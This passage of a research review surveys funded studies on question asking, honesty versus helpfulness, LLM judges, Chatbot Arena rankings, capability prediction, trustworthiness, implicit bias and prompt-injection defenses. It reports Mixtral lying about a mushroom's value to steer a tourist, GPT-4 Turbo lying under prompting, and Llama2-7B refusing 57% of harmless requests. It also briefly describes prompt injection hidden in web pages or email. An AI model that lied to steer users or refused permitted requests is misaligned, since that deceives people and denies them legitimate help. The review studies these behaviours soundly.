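The second paper from Gerstenberg's project, *STaR-GATE* (2024), by Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, is about getting a model to ask users for information it needs, such as whether someone who wants a pasta recipe is vegetarian. A principle such as "be helpful" doesn't supply that information. The team cites earlier evidence that RLHF makes models less likely to ask follow-up questions, perhaps because it usually rewards a complete answer to a single message.

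The training uses three models. The Questioner, Mistral-7B-instruct, receives an everyday request. The Roleplayer, Mixtral-8x7B-instruct, plays a user based on a detailed description of an invented life, which the Questioner does not receive. The Oracle, GPT-4, receives both the request and the description, and writes an ideal answer.

For each pair of user and request, the program simulates ten conversations of up to three questions each. It keeps the conversation that makes the original Questioner most likely to produce the Oracle's answer. The Questioner then trains on the questions in that conversation and on its own final response. The team generated 25,500 combinations of user, request and ideal answer.

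After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original's on 72% of tasks. The win rate fell to 62–65% when a different model played the user. Training on the questions alone made the model lose its ability to answer, so it only asked more questions. Training on the Oracle's ideal answers made it invent personal details the user had never mentioned.

Much of the improvement seems to have come from learning to use the user's replies, and only part of it from asking better questions. In one check, the team gave the original model the trained model's conversations and had it write the final response. Its win rate rose to just 57%, then fell back to 50% after a third round.

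No real people took part. GPT-4 wrote the user descriptions and the ideal answers and also judged the results, so the 72% partly measures agreement with GPT-4's idea of a personal answer. In a smaller experiment with Llama-3-8B in all three roles, the win rate was 65%, almost the same as with GPT-4 as the Oracle, which partly eases the concern about relying on GPT-4.

AFMR is the only funder that Andukuri and colleagues name. The award fits the work because the team needed a lot of text from GPT-4 but trained only open models. Later papers on teaching models to ask questions, including *Socratic Students* (2025), cite STaR-GATE.

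### When honesty and helpfulness conflict

The Princeton team studied existing models rather than training any. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) uses a psychology experiment to examine how models weigh these two values, which developers usually treat as compatible.

The model plays a guide in a forest where tourists pick mushrooms. Each color and pattern adds to or subtracts from a mushroom's taste, and only the guide knows the values. The guide can make one statement, such as "spotted is worth +1", before the tourist chooses among three mushrooms. A statement is honest if it is true, and helpful if it leads to a better choice. If spots are really worth +1, then "spotted is worth +2" is false but may still lead the tourist to the best mushroom.

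The team fitted the results to a formula in which the guide values λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty. At λ = 0 only honesty counts, and at λ = 1 only helpfulness does. They tested each model with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which asks it to reason step by step before answering.

| Model | True statements, direct | True, step by step | Helpful statements, direct | Helpful, step by step |
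|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B, base | 63% | 55% | 61% | 60% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, after RLHF | 91% | 57% | 72% | 83% |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 41% | 56% | 51% | 87% |
| Llama 2 70B, after RLHF | 59% | 57% | 74% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98% | 96% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 91% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 89% | 90% |

Liu and colleagues concluded that RLHF improves both honesty and helpfulness. The table supports this for direct answers, but with step-by-step reasoning, the models after RLHF were barely more honest than the base models. The developers may also have made changes other than RLHF between the base model and the released chat model, which could have affected the comparison.

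Reasoning made most of the models more helpful, but it also made Mixtral much less honest, with its λ rising from 0.50 to 0.85. In one example, Mixtral identified the best mushroom and then gave a false value for that mushroom's color to steer the tourist towards it. The size of the drop in honesty is somewhat uncertain because the team discarded answers in the wrong format, including more than a third of Mixtral's direct answers. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did not lie at all when they used reasoning.

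Prompts could still lead the models to make false statements. In a second experiment, the model had to either make a given statement or stay silent. When GPT-4 Turbo reasoned first and had no special instructions, 94% of the statements it chose to make were true. When the prompt made good mushrooms its only responsibility and allowed it to lie, 44% were true. The same pattern appeared when it played an estate agent or a waiter.

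The acknowledgements list a "Microsoft Foundation Models grant" to Griffiths without naming AFMR. The grant is almost certainly from AFMR, since Microsoft lists the paper under his project.

More recently, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect in *Think Before You Lie*. They tested several families of models on realistic moral dilemmas in which honesty has a downside, and reasoning consistently made the models more honest. Both results can be right. A lie in the mushroom game helps the listener, so more reasoning about the listener can lead a model to lie. A developer who wants to know whether reasoning makes a model more truthful would need to test both kinds of situation.

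### Who decides, and for which models

Each training method starts from a choice people make. In the max-min experiments, the researchers created two groups and told the program to look for two. If they had divided the same people by age or religion, a different group might have been the worst off. GDPO grouped people by country, although opinion within Pakistan may vary as much by region or class. Its target distribution can come from a survey, or people can set it by hand for fairness, in which case the result depends on who sets it. For SAMI, the researchers chose the themes and a language model wrote the principles.

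*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* estimates the mix of preferences in a population from people's choices without first dividing them into groups, but the developer still decides whose choices to collect. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, also argues against a single target, and proposes a minimum set of objectives that no group's preferences can override. This would stop a model from reproducing a population's cruelty, which GDPO does not prevent, but it would also make the choice of who sets those objectives more important.

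Some of these results apply to current models more clearly than others. A larger language model would not remove the averaging problem, which comes from fitting one reward model to people who disagree. It is much less certain how large the improvements would be, because the teams trained models from GPT-2 to Llama-3-70B, all far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a model that already asks good questions or follows principles well has less to gain. Even in 2024, the Princeton results differed between models, with reasoning leading Mixtral to lie while GPT-4 stayed truthful. Researchers outside the large companies still mostly work with smaller models, and the largest in *Demographic Pluralism* has 14 billion parameters.

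## What did the teams publish about measuring reliability, safety and bias?

Several of the training studies used GPT-4 to judge which of two answers was better. Ion Stoica's team at Berkeley had tested whether that practice is sound. The two papers listed under Stoica's project are probably the most widely used work from the evaluation projects. Other teams tried to predict when a model will fail, or tested models for bias, misinformation and weak security.

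### Language models as judges

Most benchmarks consist of questions with short, fixed answers that a program can mark. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, pointed out that such tests often fail to distinguish chat models that people like from the base models they were built from. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, math and coding. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs and chose between them.

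GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures leave out ties and cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, which together make up over a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With those included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice. Either way, GPT-4 agreed with a person about as often as another person would. But its agreement with people fell from nearly 100% when one model was far better to about 70% when the two were close. GPT-4 was therefore weakest at comparing a model with a slightly improved version of itself, which researchers often need to do.

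The team also looked for biases. They swapped the order of two very similar answers to see whether the verdict changed, and they padded each of 23 answers containing lists with a reworded copy of its own list, which added no information.

| Judge | Same verdict after the swap | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 91% |
| Claude-v1 | 24% | 91% |

Researchers can correct for order fairly easily by asking twice, with the answers in both orders, and counting a win only if the verdicts match. Errors in grading math were harder to correct. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, and a wrong answer could mislead it even on a problem it solved correctly when asked separately. When GPT-4 first wrote its own solution and used it as a reference, the failures fell to 3 in 20. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also rated their own answers more highly than people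 did, but Zheng and colleagues had too little data to say whether the models favored themselves.

Training LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on about 3,000 good conversations raised its score on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades, from 2.7 to 6.0 out of 10. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35 to 37. The training taught the model to write answers that GPT-4 rated more highly, but it added little knowledge. Some of the MT-Bench gain is real progress, since people also want clear answers that follow instructions, but a high score or win rate from a model judge isn't evidence that the answers are true.

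Judges built on models newer than GPT-4 make fewer of these mistakes on easy material, but they also have harder answers to judge. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested judges on difficult pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct. A judge built on GPT-4o picked the correct answer 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Researchers are still trying to make judges more consistent and less biased, for example in *FairJudge* (2026).

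### Ranking models by popular vote

The Berkeley team's other evaluation tool was Chatbot Arena, a public website. A visitor types any request, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer, a tie, or both being bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on more than 50 models by January 2024.

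A simple count of wins would flatter a model that mostly met weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a score. If models A and B have scores a and b, then:

$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,b-a}}$$

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a one-point lead raises the leader's chance to 73%. A program finds the scores that best fit all the votes, so a win over a strong model counts for more than a win over a weak one. It also calculates a margin of error for each score, and ranks one model below another only when their margins don't overlap. To save votes, the site can choose the pairs that will reduce the uncertainty most. In a simulation, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate the models' win rates to a given precision, while random pairing needed 6,800.

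To check the quality of the votes, Berkeley graduate students judged a sample of the same contests, looking up facts as they went. They agreed with the visitors in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. For example, the visitors gave GPT-4 Turbo an 81% win rate over the much weaker Llama-2-13B, while the two students gave it 89% and 87%. A popular vote of this kind somewhat undervalues accuracy, and the voters are probably mostly enthusiasts and researchers. As the team acknowledged, the vote also measures only helpfulness, so a high rank does not mean that a model is safe.

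The ranking soon mattered commercially, which gave companies a reason to aim for it. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million contests involving 243 models and made four main criticisms:

- Some companies tested many private versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to the release of Llama 4.
- Google's and OpenAI's models received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.
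- This data is useful for training. As the share of Arena data in a model's training mix rose from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test made from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.
- The site had quietly retired 205 models but officially listed only 47 as retired, and removals make the scores less reliable.

Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this interest. Another author, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, led a separate AFMR project on human oversight.

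The organizers, now called Arena, disputed much of this. They said their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test several versions. By their calculation, picking the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage disappears as new votes come in. On the usual rating scale, an 11-point lead means a 51.6% chance of winning. They also objected that the training result does not carry over to human votes, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a model as its judge.

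Arena argues convincingly that further votes will correct the score of a version that did well by luck. But they won't correct for a company having found the version that best suits Arena's visitors, who may not want what other users want, or make up for unequal access to data. The dispute over the share of open models is mostly about labels. Arena put the share at 40.9%, against the 8.8% it attributed to its critics, but Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from open-weight ones (29.7%), and the two add up to nearly Arena's figure. Arena did not contest the figure of 27 versions. It promised to mark retired models clearly and, if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in.

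*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses the votes to study whether people's standards have risen, which is possible because a changing public has judged the same fixed models for many months.

Both Berkeley papers list Microsoft as one of more than ten corporate supporters, alongside Google, IBM and Intel, but neither mentions AFMR. The MT-Bench paper came out in June 2023, before the fall call opened, so an award from that call cannot have funded it.

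### Predicting success from the abilities a task demands

A model's average score is a poor guide to whether it will answer a particular question correctly. A model that gets 80% on a math benchmark may fail an easy problem and solve a hard one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Jose Hernandez-Orallo in Valencia and colleagues at Cambridge, Microsoft and elsewhere, presents a way to predict the result for each question. It came out as a preprint in March 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. The numbers below are from the preprint.

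The team wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how long a person would take to answer it. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on every scale, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. On a sample, its agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

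A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To calculate it, the team used only questions on which no other demand was higher. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for natural science. Adding many hard science questions to the test would lower its average mark from 62% to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands can then explain a failure. For example, a model with an ability of 4 in logic but only 2 in natural science will probably fail a question that demands level 1 logic and level 4 science, because it lacks the scientific knowledge.

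The ratings also exposed weaknesses in the benchmarks. A civil service exam that is supposed to test logic also depends heavily on several other abilities. Several tests of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty. Model size mattered most for knowledge. Models trained to reason step by step did better at logic and at understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested the latter.

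To make the predictions, the team trained a simple statistical program for each of 15 models, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the question is to guess. They compared these programs with one that used the words of the question and with a language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to one it answered incorrectly. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

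| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Words of the question | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings separated successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned language model did, but they gave more accurate probabilities. Their predicted chances of success were off by about 1 percentage point on average, against 3 for the program that used the words and 4 for the language model. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training took four seconds on a laptop chip, against 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model. The ratings helped most on new benchmarks, which is the relevant case when a company puts a model to a new use. Even with the ratings, predictions were worse on new benchmarks than on familiar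 tasks, especially for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a post about the *Nature* article, puts the method's accuracy on new tasks at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. This seems to be a mistake. In the preprint, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, and an AUROC is not the share of correct predictions. On new tasks, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.85. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* had already used the 88% figure for the preprint.

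The method also covers only text, and the battery has few questions hard enough to challenge the best models, a shortage that has surely worsened since 2025. It measures what a model can do, not what it tends to do, and a model may be able to answer honestly but still not do so. A co-author argued in *recent progress on the science of evaluations* that scales for such tendencies could help test alignment, but the 18 scales do not include any. Others have used the ratings in *Scales++* (2025) to choose smaller sets of test questions, which makes testing cheaper.

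This study has the clearest link to AFMR of any in this section. The program is acknowledged in the paper and on the project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, and Microsoft also credits the program. The team ran the OpenAI models through Azure. It is also the only paper on the program's publications page, where Microsoft Research lists it three times, although Hernandez-Orallo's project entry has no paper. Some authors worked at Microsoft Research Asia, so Microsoft contributed more than the grant.

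### Trustworthiness and hidden bias

In *TrustLLM*, from Lichao Sun's project at Lehigh, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed eight dimensions of trustworthiness and tested models on six: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. They did not test transparency or accountability. Questioning a model can reveal little about either, because both depend largely on what the developer discloses and who is held responsible for mistakes.

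The team ran 16 models on more than 30 datasets. More capable models were generally more trustworthy, and companies' closed models mostly did better than open ones, though a few open models came close. Some models were too cautious. Llama2-7B refused 57% of a set of harmless requests that looked dangerous. Such a model could still score well on a test that counted only refusals of harmful requests. Even GPT-4, the best model at recognizing stereotypes, was right only about 65% of the time. All 16 models are now obsolete, so the ranking is of historical interest, but safety tests still need harmless requests as a control.

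Fairness tests often ask a model directly about a stereotype, which a well-trained model rejects. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) borrowed a less direct method from psychology. Thomas Griffiths, whose group at Princeton also ran the mushroom experiment on honesty, was a co-author.

Their word-association task gives the model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words about home and work. The model has to put one of the names next to each word. If it keeps pairing Julia with home and Ben with work, it has reproduced the stereotype without stating it. In the decision task, the model chooses, for example, which of two people should lead a workshop on management and which should lead one on the home. The task uses a relative choice because psychologists have found that comparing two candidates reveals bias better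 than rating each one alone.

Eight models that showed little bias on standard tests showed widespread bias on these tasks, across 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The word associations also helped to predict the decisions. This matters more than the associations themselves, since stereotyped associations do no harm until they affect how a model treats someone. The decisions were artificial, however, because the models had little more than names to go on when assigning roles. A real employer would supply work histories, which might reduce or hide the effect. The eight models also predate today's, so the size of the bias may have changed. Even so, a model's stated views are weak evidence of how it will choose.

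### Misinformation and prompt injection

Microsoft lists *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* among the papers from Kai Shu's project on factual errors at the Illinois Institute of Technology. Chen and Shu (2023) compared false texts written by people with versions by language models that had the same meaning. Human evaluators were worse at spotting the models' versions, and so were detectors, which were language models instructed to judge whether a text was true. Since the content was the same, the difference must lie in the style.

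That comparison is well designed, but the human evaluators were a small group of online workers who saw the texts without the usual clues, such as who had posted them. The study shows that a model can make a false claim more convincing, but not how many people would believe it in practice. Detectors and writing models have both improved since 2023, so the study's detection rates are a poor guide to today's. Its first version came out in September 2023, the month Microsoft planned to notify the winners of the fall call, so credits from that call are very unlikely to have paid for the original experiments.

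Neil Gong's team at Duke tested defenses against prompt injection, such as instructions hidden in a web page or email that a model processes. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, which Microsoft lists under the project, compared ten defenses across ten models and seven tasks and found none adequate. Defenses meant to prevent attacks either failed too often or made the model worse at its normal tasks, and the best detection method still missed some attacks.

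Microsoft also lists several papers on attacks against models' safety training, including work by Soujanya Poria's team at the Singapore University of Technology and Design.
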